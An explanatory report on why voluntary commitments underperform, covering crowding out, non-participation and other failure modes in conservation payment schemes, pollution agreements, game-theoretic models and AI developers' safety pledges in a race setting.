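# Why voluntary commitments fail: lost motivation or non-participation, from conservation schemes to AI safety pledges

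## How a voluntary scheme can fail, and how to tell the failures apart

In a voluntary scheme, people, companies or other actors choose whether to take on obligations that the law does not impose. Governments, charities and trade associations have run such schemes for decades to protect forests and reduce pollution, and AI companies have more recently made similar promises about the safety of their models. Most schemes rely on an external incentive, meaning a payment, penalty, rule, threat or market reward that comes from outside the actor.

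When a voluntary scheme achieves very little, the reason is often unclear. Suppose a government offers landowners money to leave their woods standing, and five years later the woods have shrunk about as fast as before. The money may have weakened the owners' own reasons for looking after the woods enough to cancel its benefit. Or the owners who meant to clear their land may never have signed up. Satellite images would look much the same in either case, but an official would want to respond to lost goodwill by paying less or presenting the money differently, and to poor recruitment by paying more or looking harder for owners who plan to clear.

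Payments for ecosystem services (PES) programmes pay landholders on condition that they conserve or restore nature, for example by leaving forest intact or planting trees. A voluntary pollution programme invites companies to do more for the environment than the law requires, usually in return for public recognition, technical advice or lighter inspection. A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to take a precaution that no law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

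Firms can face considerable pressure to join a "voluntary" scheme. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, use the word to mean only that the state does not require firms to join. Customers may still insist on membership, and campaigners may shame a company into it. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, sort the programmes by who writes the terms: a government that then invites firms to join, a government and firms in negotiation, or firms and their trade associations alone. They treat a programme's effectiveness as depending mainly on how many firms join and how much each one changes on average.

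### Crowding out and non-participation

Crowding out occurs when an external incentive weakens intrinsic motivation, and the opposite effect is called crowding in. Psychologists tend to reserve "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because the activity itself is satisfying, and Cinner, Barnes and colleagues (2020) define it that way in *Markets and the crowding out of conservation‐relevant behavior*. Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, consider this narrow sense less relevant to conservation. They include every non-monetary motive, such as self-image, personal norms and the wish to avoid guilt. This report uses the broad sense from here on. For a company, the nearest equivalent is the values of the managers who make the decision.

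Several mechanisms could produce crowding out. An owner who saw a wood as a family duty may start to see it as a source of income, which is known as frame-shifting. Payment may release people from a sense of moral responsibility, and people who dislike control may resist a scheme that gives them less say over their own land. The economists Bowles and Polanía-Reyes add that an incentive leads people to draw conclusions about whoever introduced it. A heavy fine, for instance, might lead people to think the authorities expect them to cheat.

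Non-participation means that an eligible actor never joins the scheme, because it refuses, never gets round to it or doesn't know the scheme exists. This can happen without any loss of motivation. Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, point to the ordinary obstacles to enrolling: learning that the programme exists, filling in the forms, buying seedlings before any money arrives, and trusting the organisation that runs it. Companies are also tempted to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint or good name without contributing. If most chemical firms improve the industry's reputation, the firms that stayed out benefit too.

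The two explanations can overlap. A landowner who has protected a wood for years out of conscience might refuse a contract because they find the offer of money insulting. Under the definitions used here, that counts as non-participation, although the cause is the owner's motives. Join rates alone would not show this cause, so someone would have to ask the people who declined.

### Selective enrolment, non-compliance and legal substitution

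In selective enrolment, an actor joins but commits only the land, factories or AI models that would have met the scheme's terms anyway. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) gives the example of a woman who owns 20 hectares of forest and wants to clear 4 of them. If the contract lets her choose which land to enrol, she enrols the other 16, is paid for them and clears the 4. She has honoured every term, but her conservation lacks additionality, meaning that the same forest would have survived without the programme. A manufacturer could do the same by entering only its cleanest factory.

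Non-compliance means that an actor joins a scheme but does not do what it promised. Potoski and Prakash call this shirking and treat it separately from recruiting members. Firms may shirk because nobody monitors or punishes them, or because it carries no stigma in their industry. Other firms, especially small ones, may lack the staff or knowledge to meet their obligations. Verification by an outside party can expose shirking. It would not address selective enrolment, because an inspector who walked the woman's 16 hectares would find every tree in place.

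Legal substitution occurs when a voluntary promise lapses because a law now covers the same conduct, with no change in motivation. A company might drop its pledge to publish test results once a statute requires publication, and the missing pledge would not be evidence of lost commitment. Overlap with the law can also make a scheme look more effective than it is. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency ran a programme called 33/50, which asked firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals. As Coglianese and Nash note, binding rules under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, already required firms to phase out two of the chemicals. Firms would have had to make those cuts even without the programme.

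### What each failure predicts

The entries below are expectations that follow from the definitions. A real scheme may suffer from several failures at once.

| Failure | How many join | What joiners do while the incentive runs | What joiners do after it ends, compared with people who never had the offer | What non-participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | No firm prediction | Often behave better, because the incentive still works on them | Behave worse | May behave worse too, if they saw others take the money |
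| Non-participation | Few, or few of those who matter | Keep their promises and change their conduct | Behave about the same, or better if habits last | Carry on as before |
| Selective enrolment | Often many | Keep their promises but change little overall | Behave about the same | Carry on as before |
| Non-compliance | Often many, above all where nobody checks | Break their promises | Behave about the same | Carry on as before |
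| Legal substitution | Members leave or let promises lapse once the law arrives | Keep up the conduct that the law now requires | Behave about the same, since the law binds both groups | Change their conduct too, if the law binds them |

Crowding out is hardest to see while payments continue, because a landholder may be conserving for the money, from conviction, or both. Ezzine-de-Blas, Corbera and Lapeyre (2019) argue in *Payments for environmental services and motivation crowding* that a change in motives will show more clearly in the long term, once payments have stopped. They call it an "undermining effect" when crowding out leaves conservation lower than it was before payments began.

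By itself, a drop in conservation when the money stops is therefore weak evidence of lost motivation. People who conserved for the payment have no reason to continue without it. *No pay, no care*, a case study of a Ugandan scheme, makes this point, citing earlier work on payments for ecosystem services (PES). A return to the old level shows only that the incentive has gone. Even a fall below the old level could have another cause, such as a new road or a rise in crop prices, so the table compares former participants with people who face the same roads and prices but were never offered the scheme.

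The other failures leave different traces. Evaluators can detect non-compliance by checking while the incentive is still running. To detect selective enrolment, they have to measure land both inside and outside the contract. Legal substitution should produce a change among non-participants around when the law takes effect, which none of the other failures would.

### Why joiners and non-joiners make a poor comparison

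Comparing those who joined a scheme with those who did not is an unreliable way to judge it, because the two groups probably differed before it began. This is known as the selection problem. Jack and Jayachandran explain that an offer of payment is most attractive to landholders who can qualify without changing anything. The gap between joiners and non-joiners therefore combines the effect of the scheme with differences in what each group would have done anyway.

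Suppose 100 owners have one wood each, and 60 intend to keep their woods while 40 intend to clear them. When a PES programme opens, all 60 keepers join, because it pays them for what they already planned to do, and so do 10 of the would-be clearers. A year later, the 70 joiners still have their woods and the 30 non-joiners have cleared theirs. The programme saved only the 10 woods that would otherwise have been cleared, but comparing joiners with non-joiners would credit it with saving all 70.

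The comparison can also understate what the programme achieved. If tedious paperwork mostly deters owners who would have conserved anyway, the joiners will be the more destructive group. Researchers can try to match joiners with non-joiners on observable traits, such as farm size or distance from a road, but they usually cannot observe an owner's plans.

Companies pose the same difficulty. A firm that joins a pollution programme because regulators and customers already watch it closely would probably have reduced its emissions without the programme. Coglianese and Nash add that governments rarely record firms' performance before a programme starts or have comparable figures for firms outside it.

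Surveys of motivation have the same problem. Suppose that after five years of payments, a scheme's members care less about nature than their neighbours do. The payments may have made them care less, or the scheme may have attracted people who cared mainly about money from the start.

### What random assignment of the offer adds

A lottery solves much of this. If 100 of 200 owners like those in the example are chosen by lot to receive the offer of payment, the groups with and without the offer should each contain roughly 60 keepers and 40 clearers, because the draw does not depend on the owners' plans. Suppose that after a year 70 woods are still standing in the group with the offer and 60 in the group without it. The difference of 10 percentage points is the effect of making the offer.

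This is an intention-to-treat comparison, which counts everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, whether or not they joined. The term comes from medicine. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) explains it with a Brazilian trial of two kinds of breathing support, in which doctors switched some patients to the other treatment when they got worse. Regrouping those patients by the treatment they ended up with would mean comparing people partly by how ill they had become, which would remove the benefit of the lottery. The tutorial *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* explains that researchers also need to measure the outcome for everyone in the lottery. In a forest trial, that includes owners who moved away or lost interest.

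The comparison answers a question about the offer, so it takes in the people who turned the offer down. If *s* is the share of people who join, then:

intention-to-treat effect = *s* × (average effect on joiners) + (1 − *s*) × (average effect on those who do not join)

Analysts often assume that the offer has no effect on people who decline it. The last term is then zero, and dividing the overall effect by *s* gives the effect on joiners. In the example, 10 points divided by 0.7 is about 14 points, which is right because 10 of the 70 joiners changed their plans.

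Vorlaufer and colleagues reject that step for PES, because people who miss out on payments may resent it or may begin to think of forests in terms of money. If five of the keepers in the example instead heard about the programme too late and cleared their woods in annoyance at their neighbours' payments, 65 woods would stand in the group with the offer, and the difference from the other group would be 5 points. Dividing by the 65 per cent who joined would give an effect on joiners of about 8 points, when the true figure is about 15. The intention-to-treat figure would still be correct, because it counts the harm among outsiders along with the gain among joiners, but for the same reason it can hide opposite effects that offset each other.

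An intention-to-treat figure should be reported with the join rate, because different failures can produce the same figure. In the original example, 70 owners joined and the scheme saved 10 woods, so most of the payments changed nothing. A scheme that attracted only 10 owners, all of whom had meant to clear their woods, would produce the same 10 points. Every payment would have changed an owner's decision, and the scheme's problem would be non-participation.

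The lottery is most useful for detecting crowding out after the payments end. In the original example, suppose the 10 owners who had kept their woods only for the money now clear them. That leaves 60 woods standing in each group, and nothing suggests that motives have changed. An analyst who counted only that year's clearing would see 10 woods lost in the group that had the offer and none in the other, and could easily mistake postponed clearing for crowding out. If only 52 woods remained in the group that had the offer, at least eight owners must have cleared woods they would have kept without any scheme, and crowding out would be the natural explanation.

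Random assignment still has limits. Owners who were not offered payments may hear about them and change their behaviour, which would make the two groups harder to compare. A small trial can also miss a modest effect. The method is hardly practical for AI safety commitments, because only a handful of companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Researchers have to rely on weaker evidence about them, such as what a company did before it made a promise and what else had changed by the time it dropped one.

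### Which remedy fits which failure

If crowding out is the problem, it makes sense to weaken the incentive or change how people understand it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies can minimize crowding out and may even reverse it. A payment that landholders see as recognition of their skill might do less damage than the same sum from an agency that seems to distrust them. But a very low payment may also put people off.

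Non-participation calls for roughly the opposite response: a larger payment, a simpler form, or more effort to reach those whose conduct would change. A government that mistakes non-participation for crowding out will cut an incentive that was already too small to attract participants. If it mistakes crowding out for non-participation, it will spend more on a payment that is weakening the motives it was meant to support.

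Selective enrolment is a fault in the scheme's terms. A contract could require the owner of the 20 hectares to enrol all of them or none, but she would then be less likely to take part and comply. Programmes for companies involve a similar trade-off, since Potoski and Prakash expect stricter standards to attract fewer members. Non-compliance requires verification and penalties when firms are cheating, and training or technical help when they cannot do what they promised. Monitoring may also reduce people's own motivation if they take it as a sign of distrust.

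When a law replaces a voluntary promise, no remedy is needed if the law covers everything the promise did. If the law is narrower, the public loses the parts of the promise that the law leaves out.

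## Formal models of joining, complying and losing motivation

When few landholders join a scheme, the enrolment figures don't show why the others stayed away. Jack and Jayachandran built a simple model of the decision to join. With one addition, it shows how lost motivation and tedious paperwork can produce identical enrolment figures while the payments last.

### The decision to join

Every landholder in the model has a cost of conserving, *a*, such as the income from crops she could have grown on cleared land. The cost is negative if she gains more from keeping her trees than from felling them. Joining the scheme also takes time, effort and perhaps money, which together make up an enrolment cost, *t*. If the scheme pays *p*, she joins when

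*p* > *a* + *t*

Jack and Jayachandran consider a group of landholders whose conservation costs are the integers from −5 to 10, with one landholder at each cost. The scheme pays each participant 5, and each person who conserves only because of the scheme produces a public benefit worth 10. If joining costs nothing, the ten landholders with costs from −5 to 4 join. The five with negative costs would have conserved anyway, so only the other five are additional. (The landholder with a cost of zero is counted as needing the payment.) The scheme produces a benefit of 50, and the government pays out 50.

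Now suppose that joining costs everyone 3. Only landholders with conservation costs below 2 still find it worthwhile, so seven join, two of whom are additional. The government spends 35 and gets a benefit of 20. The three landholders who dropped out were all additional. People who would have conserved anyway give up nothing by conserving, so they will put up with more paperwork for the same payment.

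In practice, some people find joining harder than others. Jack and Jayachandran compare four patterns among the ten landholders who would join if joining were free. The average enrolment cost is 4.5 in the last three rows of the table below.

| Who faces high enrolment costs | Joiners | Additional joiners | Public benefit | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| No link with conservation costs | 6 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
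| Mainly those with high conservation costs | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Mainly those with low conservation costs | 9 | 5 | 50 | 45 |

In the last row, the paperwork deters only one landholder, who would have conserved without the scheme, and the government gets slightly better value than if joining were free. This can happen only if enrolment costs fall, on average, by more than one unit for every unit that conservation costs rise.

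### Adding lost motivation to the example

Jack and Jayachandran leave crowding out aside, but a rise in *a* can represent it. Suppose again that joining is free, but that the payments permanently weaken landholders' attachment to their woods and so raise everyone's cost of conserving by 2. The eight landholders whose costs originally ran from −5 to 2 now have costs from −3 to 4, and they join. When the payments end, only the three whose costs are still negative go on conserving, whereas five would have conserved without the scheme.

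Another scheme leaves motives unchanged but has an enrolment cost of 2. Because the joining condition adds *a* and *t* together, the same eight landholders join, the same eight woods stay standing and the government pays the same 40. The schemes differ only after the payments stop, when five landholders conserve under the scheme with the enrolment cost and three under the one that weakens motives.

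We therefore cannot tell why enrolment is low from the enrolment figure or from the amount of conservation done while payments last, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Abolishing the paperwork would return enrolment to ten in the second scheme but would not help the first, which has no paperwork. Raising the payment to 7 would bring enrolment to ten in either scheme, provided the larger sum did not further weaken landholders' motivation. It would not make the two landholders who no longer conserve unpaid willing to do so again.

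These results depend on strong simplifications. Jack and Jayachandran assume that everyone who joins also complies. They also treat conservation as all or nothing, so their model leaves out owners who enrol only the parcels they already meant to conserve.

### How an incentive can weaken values

The rise of 2 in the example is arbitrary. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, give an account of what might determine its size. They model a citizen who decides how much to contribute to a public project and receives a subsidy, *s*, for each unit she contributes. The subsidy has a direct effect, because it makes contributing cheaper. It may also have an indirect effect, by changing how much her values count in the decision. In slightly simplified notation, the total effect of introducing the subsidy, per unit of subsidy, is

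1 + *v* × (*f* / *s* + *m*)

The 1 is the direct effect, and *v* is the strength of her values before anyone offered her money. An incentive changes *v* by a proportion *f* regardless of its size, and each unit of subsidy changes it by a further proportion *m*. If the total is less than 1, the incentive has crowded out some of her motivation. If the total is negative, she contributes less than she would have without the incentive, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call strong crowding out.

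Suppose her values are worth 10 to her for each unit she contributes, and a payment of any size cuts them by 30 per cent, a loss of 3. A subsidy of 2 then leaves her with less reason to contribute than before, and the formula gives −0.5. A subsidy of 5 more than covers the loss, and the formula gives 0.4. She then contributes more than she did unpaid, but less than she would have if her values had stayed the same.

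In this case the damage comes from paying anything at all, so a very small payment is the worst choice and a larger one can fix the problem. If instead each extra unit of subsidy destroys more than one unit of motivation, every increase makes things worse. In both cases the loss grows with *v*, because the people who already cared most have the most motivation to lose.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that an incentive can improve behaviour and still crowd out motivation, which researchers sometimes overlook. The right comparison is with what the incentive would have achieved if values had not changed. In the landholder example, the payments raised the number of conservers from five to eight, but with motives intact the number would have been ten.

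Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identify four ways incentives could affect values. An incentive carries information about whoever set it, signals what conduct is appropriate (which can cause frame-shifting), and may threaten people's autonomy. Widespread use of incentives may also affect preference formation by changing which values people acquire.

A single case can fit several of these explanations. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. On Christmas and New Year's Day, ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in the following year. The firefighters may have felt distrusted, begun to treat the 15 days as an entitlement, or resented the control. Laboratory experiments can separate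 these reactions more easily than an anecdote.

The fourth channel works more slowly. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model by Hwang and Bowles in which some people contribute to the public good and others look after themselves. People gradually copy behaviour that pays well and behaviour that seems common. A subsidy makes contributing pay better, which should attract more contributors. But onlookers may think that contributors are doing it for the money. They then underestimate how many of their neighbours are public-spirited, so fewer people adopt public-spirited values. The subsidy does lasting harm if this second effect is larger than the first. Hwang and Bowles assume that onlookers misread subsidised contributions this way, but an experiment could test it.

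The channels also differ in whether their effects last after the incentive ends. In the first three, the incentive is a signal about the situation, and people's old values can return when the signal disappears. Only the fourth changes the values. The landholders whose costs rose permanently are an example of the fourth. If their costs had fallen back when the payments stopped, five of them would have kept conserving, and there would have been no sign of crowding out afterwards, even though the scheme had lost two participants the whole time it ran. A trial that measures crowding out only after payments end would miss this temporary effect.

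### Industry agreements and free riders

A landholder in these models can ignore what her neighbours do, but a company deciding whether to sign an industry agreement usually has to consider what other companies will do, because it may receive much of the benefit even if it doesn't sign. *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements* (Carraro, Brau and Golfetto, 2001) models this problem, and *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) gives a fuller version.

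A regulator offers a pollution agreement to identical firms that compete in the same market. Each firm decides whether to sign. All firms then choose how much to produce, and signatories also choose how much pollution to cut. The agreement lowers signatories' costs, perhaps because they share technical knowledge or because the government drops plans for a tax. These savings grow with the number of signatories and the size of their cuts. A share β of the savings also reaches the firms that did not sign.

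Suppose that *K* firms sign and each makes the same cut in pollution. For each unit of that cut, a signatory's production costs fall by *K* − δ, where δ is the cost of taking part. A non-signatory's costs fall by β*K*. Signatories therefore have the lower production costs only when

*K* > δ / (1 − β)

If δ is 0.5, at least three firms have to sign when outsiders receive 80 per cent of the savings, and more than ten when outsiders receive 95 per cent. If outsiders receive 100 per cent, no number is enough. Passing this threshold still does not make signing worthwhile, because signatories also pay for the pollution cuts.

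An agreement is stable when no signatory would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given what the others are doing. In this model, either all firms or none tend to join, because every firm prefers to stay out below some critical number of signatories and to be in above it. Brau and Carraro therefore recommend a clause under which the agreement takes effect only once enough firms have signed. They cite a count in which all but 2 of 122 multilateral environmental treaties had a minimum participation rule, but they knew of no equivalent in agreements between firms. They also advise regulators to keep membership open, because signatories with a cost advantage would like to shut out their competitors.

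Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find instead that an agreement can succeed even if some firms never join. In their simplest example, two firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. The table lists Firm 1's profit first, then Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
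|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to join, it does better by staying out, which earns it 100 rather than 96. If it expects Firm 2 to stay out, it does better by joining, because making the whole cut alone earns it 84, compared with 64 under the tax. The same is true of Firm 2. So one firm joins, the other free rides, and the industry meets its target with a participation rate of 50 per cent. Together the two firms earn 184, less than the 192 they would have earned by splitting the cut equally.

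The lone participant stays in because leaving would trigger the tax. Brau and Carraro explain the difference between the two models by noting that a firm has a strong reason to stay when its departure would bring down the whole agreement. Without the threat of a tax, both firms could stay out and earn 100 each, so neither would join.

Both models describe firms that care only about profit, so they have no other motivation to crowd out. They also assume compliance. Brau and Carraro count a firm as a signatory only if it reduces its pollution, and treat a firm that signs but does nothing as a free rider. That is reasonable for studying participation, but a regulator cannot tell from a list of signatures which firms have reduced their pollution without verification.

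### Joining and complying as separate choices

*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) separates the decision to make a promise from the decision to keep it. Two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Han's main numerical example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Before the game, each player decides whether to accept an agreement to cooperate. The agreement exists only if both accept, and they then share its running cost, ε.

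A strategy specifies whether a player accepts the agreement, cooperates if it exists, and cooperates if it does not. These three yes-or-no choices give eight strategies. The important one is the conditional cooperator, who accepts the agreement, keeps it, and defects when the other player refuses to sign. An institution has a budget of *u* per player to spend on punishing broken promises or rewarding kept ones. The table groups the eight strategies into four pairs and shows what each earns against a conditional cooperator.

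| Strategy | No incentive | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins and complies | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε/2 + *u* |
| Joins and breaks the promise | 2 − ε/2 | 2 − ε/2 − *u* | 2 − ε/2 |
| Stays out and defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out and cooperates | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With no incentive, players always do better by breaking their promise than by keeping it. Either punishment or reward corrects this if the budget, *u*, is more than 1, the cost of cooperating. Under punishment, joining and complying beats staying out only if ε, the cost of running the agreement, is below 2. A larger budget doesn't raise this limit, because the institution cannot punish someone who never promised anything. Rewarding compliance also makes joining more attractive, so with a budget of 2, players will accept an agreement that costs up to 6 to run.

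Han then lets the institution spend part of its budget on rewarding people simply for being willing to join. Under his payoffs, with a budget of 2, spending a quarter on sign-up rewards and the rest on punishment doubles the highest workable running cost from 2 to 4, and the 1.5 left for punishment still deters cheating. If more than half the budget goes to sign-up rewards, the rest is too little to deter cheating, and players who join and then break their promises take over, so the scheme's problem becomes non-compliance instead of non-participation.

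Players in the model tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than work out the best strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers playing something else cannot spread. The conditional cooperator is stable only if the budget is large enough and players occasionally make mistakes about whether to join. Without mistakes, the conditional cooperator earns exactly as much as a more trusting player who signs, complies and also cooperates with people who refuse to sign. Trusting players can then multiply until defectors exploit them. Mistakes expose the trusting players' weakness earlier. A later paper, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), applies a similar structure to firms that agree to adopt different technologies, where the firm that gets the more profitable technology compensates the other.

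Han assumes that the institution has money and knows who broke a promise. He also assumes that a unit of budget buys as much reward as punishment, though he acknowledges that rewards may become expensive when most people comply. His model leaves out crowding out, but it is easy to add. Suppose the threat of punishment makes cooperation feel more burdensome, raising its cost from 1 to 1.5. The institution then needs a budget above 1.5 to deter cheating, and the highest running cost that players will accept drops from 2 to 1. Lost motivation would show up as fewer members and more broken promises, both of which could have other causes.

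### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to two developers racing for a large prize. At each step, a developer can work safely, which costs money, or skip precautions and move 1.5 times as fast. The first to complete about 100 steps wins the prize, and developers that finish together share it. A winner that skipped precautions throughout may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

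The probability of disaster determines both whether the developers should work safely and whether they will. At these speeds, if the probability is below about 33 per cent, both earn more on average by working unsafely. Above about 78 per cent, safe work prevails without any intervention. Between those values, both would be better off if both worked safely, but each is tempted to rush and take the whole prize.

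The developers may first agree to work safely. There are five strategies:

- join, work safely if the other developer also joins, and punish it if it cheats;
- join and work safely on the same condition, but leave punishment to others;
- join and work unsafely;
- stay out and work unsafely;
- stay out and work safely.

The first two strategies switch to unsafe work if the other developer refuses to join. Punishment slows the cheat and may also slow the punisher. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, and the punisher's speed falls by 0.3. In another, an outside institution does the punishing.

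Han and colleagues find that developers who join and punish come to dominate over much of the middle range. A rival gains nothing against them by staying out, because they show restraint only toward those who do the same. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the punished, some developers who join and cheat survive. When disaster is unlikely, most developers openly stay out and work unsafely. Han and colleagues consider this a good outcome and an advantage over penalizing all unsafe work, which would slow development that is worth the risk.

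That conclusion depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses anything, so a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the public could also suffer, the range in which unsafe work is desirable would shrink or vanish. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms in the race.

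Commitments in the model are also enforced once a developer chooses to make one. Cheating is detected by the next step and reliably punished. The results therefore apply to enforced promises and provide little evidence about whether developers would keep a promise that nobody checks.

A recent experiment casts some doubt on the central role of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a short race in which unsafe work was again 1.5 times as fast. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe work. In the 2021 model those values lie on opposite sides of the 78 per cent boundary, although the two games differ in length and other details. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe work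 after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Players could not make commitments, so the experiment could not test whether an agreement would have reduced unsafe choices.

These models involve pairs, and a developer that can't find a willing partner races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what happens if one company holds back anyway. In the baseline, every company puts 50 per cent of its resources into research and the industry's risk of disaster is 75 per cent. One company then cuts its research almost to nothing, and its rivals cut theirs to 35 per cent because they face less competition. The risk falls to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that would follow if a common rule held every company to the same limit as the one that held back. That company has kept its word completely, and most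 of the remaining risk comes from the companies that never joined it.

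## Experiments on whether payments and rules erode motivation

In theory, an incentive can take away more motivation than it adds. Three studies published between 1997 and 2000 did much to persuade economists that this also happens in practice.

### Nuclear waste, late parents and a shared resource

In the 1990s the Swiss authorities were looking for somewhere to store nuclear waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked 305 residents whether they would accept a site near their homes, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the researchers added an offer of compensation worth thousands of dollars per person, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The size of the offer made no difference.

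This is strong crowding out in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's terms, because fewer people were willing after the offer of money than before it. The drop apparently came from offering any money at all. If so, the Bowles and Polanía-Reyes formula suggests that a large enough sum should reverse it, but no amount that Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tried did so. However, the residents were responding to offers in a questionnaire, and nobody received any money.

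In the second study, *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini tested real penalties at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then charged parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four carried on as before. Over the next 12 weeks, lateness rose at the centres with the fine and stayed high after they dropped it.

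Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that a penalty can change what people know. Before the fine, parents may have been unsure how a centre would react to repeated lateness. Afterwards they knew that it would cost them 10 shekels, and they still knew this when the fine was gone. This could explain the result even if parents felt as guilty as before, so the result doesn't prove, as many readers think, that they stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time.

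The third study is closer to conservation. In *Local environmental control and institutional crowding-out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) had villagers in rural Colombia play a game about a shared natural resource. Each player could earn more by taking more, at the expense of the rest of the group. Some groups faced a weakly enforced limit on what each person could take. Other groups had no limit, but their members could talk to each other. Players who faced the limit began to choose more selfishly, and their groups did worse than the groups that could talk, although standard economic theory predicted that even a weakly enforced limit would help.

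A government might conclude that it should encourage users to talk before it sends inspectors. The rule's poor result doesn't show that well-enforced rules would also fail, since a rule that people can safely ignore may be the worst kind. It restricts them and suggests that the authorities distrust them, but gives them little reason to comply.

### Payment games with farmers and forest users

Researchers have since run similar games with people whom a payments for ecosystem services (PES) programme might enrol. In these "lab-in-the-field" experiments, farmers or forest users make decisions about imaginary land and earn real money based on their own and others' choices.

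*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 16 such experiments, in which 2,894 people made 44,540 decisions. On average, people conserved more while payments ran, and the payments did not reduce conservation after they ended. Payments worked better where the players themselves benefited from conservation than where outsiders did. Vorlaufer and colleagues found no systematic difference between these two situations in crowding effects after payments stopped.

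They conclude that the experiments do not support the common warning that payments and rules crowd out motivation, but they question how well the experiments measure this effect and how far the results apply elsewhere. An average effect near zero can also hide harm in some places and benefits in others. The individual experiments show more clearly what players faced.

One of the larger ones took place around the Santurbán highlands of north-east Colombia. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022), in *Temporary PES do not crowd out and may crowd in lab-in-the-field forest*, ran 35 sessions with 676 farmers in 2019 and 2021. Their game worked as follows:

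- Players formed groups of four. In each round every player divided four units of land between forest and crops.
- A unit of crops earned its owner 600 pesos. A unit of forest earned 200 pesos for each member of the group, including its owner. A player who chose forest therefore gave up 400 pesos, while the other three gained 600 between them.
- After four rounds, most groups received a payment for conserving. Under the individual version, players earned an extra 450 pesos for each unit of forest, which made forest worth 50 pesos more to them than crops. Under the collective version, the payment depended on how much forest the whole group conserved. In 2019 each member received 1,800 pesos, but only if the group put all 16 of its units under forest. The 2021 sessions used a different threshold.
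- Four rounds later the payment ended, either for every group in the session or for most of them. Everyone then played four more rounds.

Some groups played all 12 rounds without payment. *Ending Ecoservices Payments Does Not Crowd Out Lab-in-the-Field Conservation* (2022), a paper on the 308 farmers who played in 2019, reports the average forest per player at each stage.

| Groups | Rounds 1–4, before payment | Rounds 5–8, during payment | Rounds 9–12, after payment |
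|---|---|---|---|
| Never paid | 2.01 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Individual payment, ended for everyone | 1.81 | 2.86 | 1.76 |
| Individual payment, ended for these groups but not for others | 1.55 | 2.69 | 1.85 |
| Collective payment, ended for everyone | 1.76 | 2.76 | 1.43 |
| Collective payment, ended for these groups but not for others | 1.70 | 2.92 | 1.74 |

Cooperation usually declines over the course of games like this, with or without payments, so a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that payments crowded out motivation. Players whose collective payment ended for everyone conserved 0.33 units less at the end than at the start, but players who were never paid cut back by more, 0.46 units.

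Moros and colleagues found the same pattern in their full sample. Conservation was no lower after the payments than before them, while it declined among players who were never paid. They suggest the payments may have caused some crowding in, at least in the short run. The evidence for crowding in is weaker than the evidence that the payments did no harm. In 2019 only 44 players were in never-paid groups, and they began with more forest than any of the others, so they had more room to decline. By the last four rounds, their average was within the range of the groups that had lost a payment.

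Under the individual payment (middle column), farmers put an average of fewer than three of their four units under forest, although planting all four would have earned them the most money. Some may have disliked taking the payment. Others may not have realized that forest now paid more. If so, confusion may also partly explain the forest they planted in the unpaid rounds, which researchers usually interpret as evidence of public spirit.

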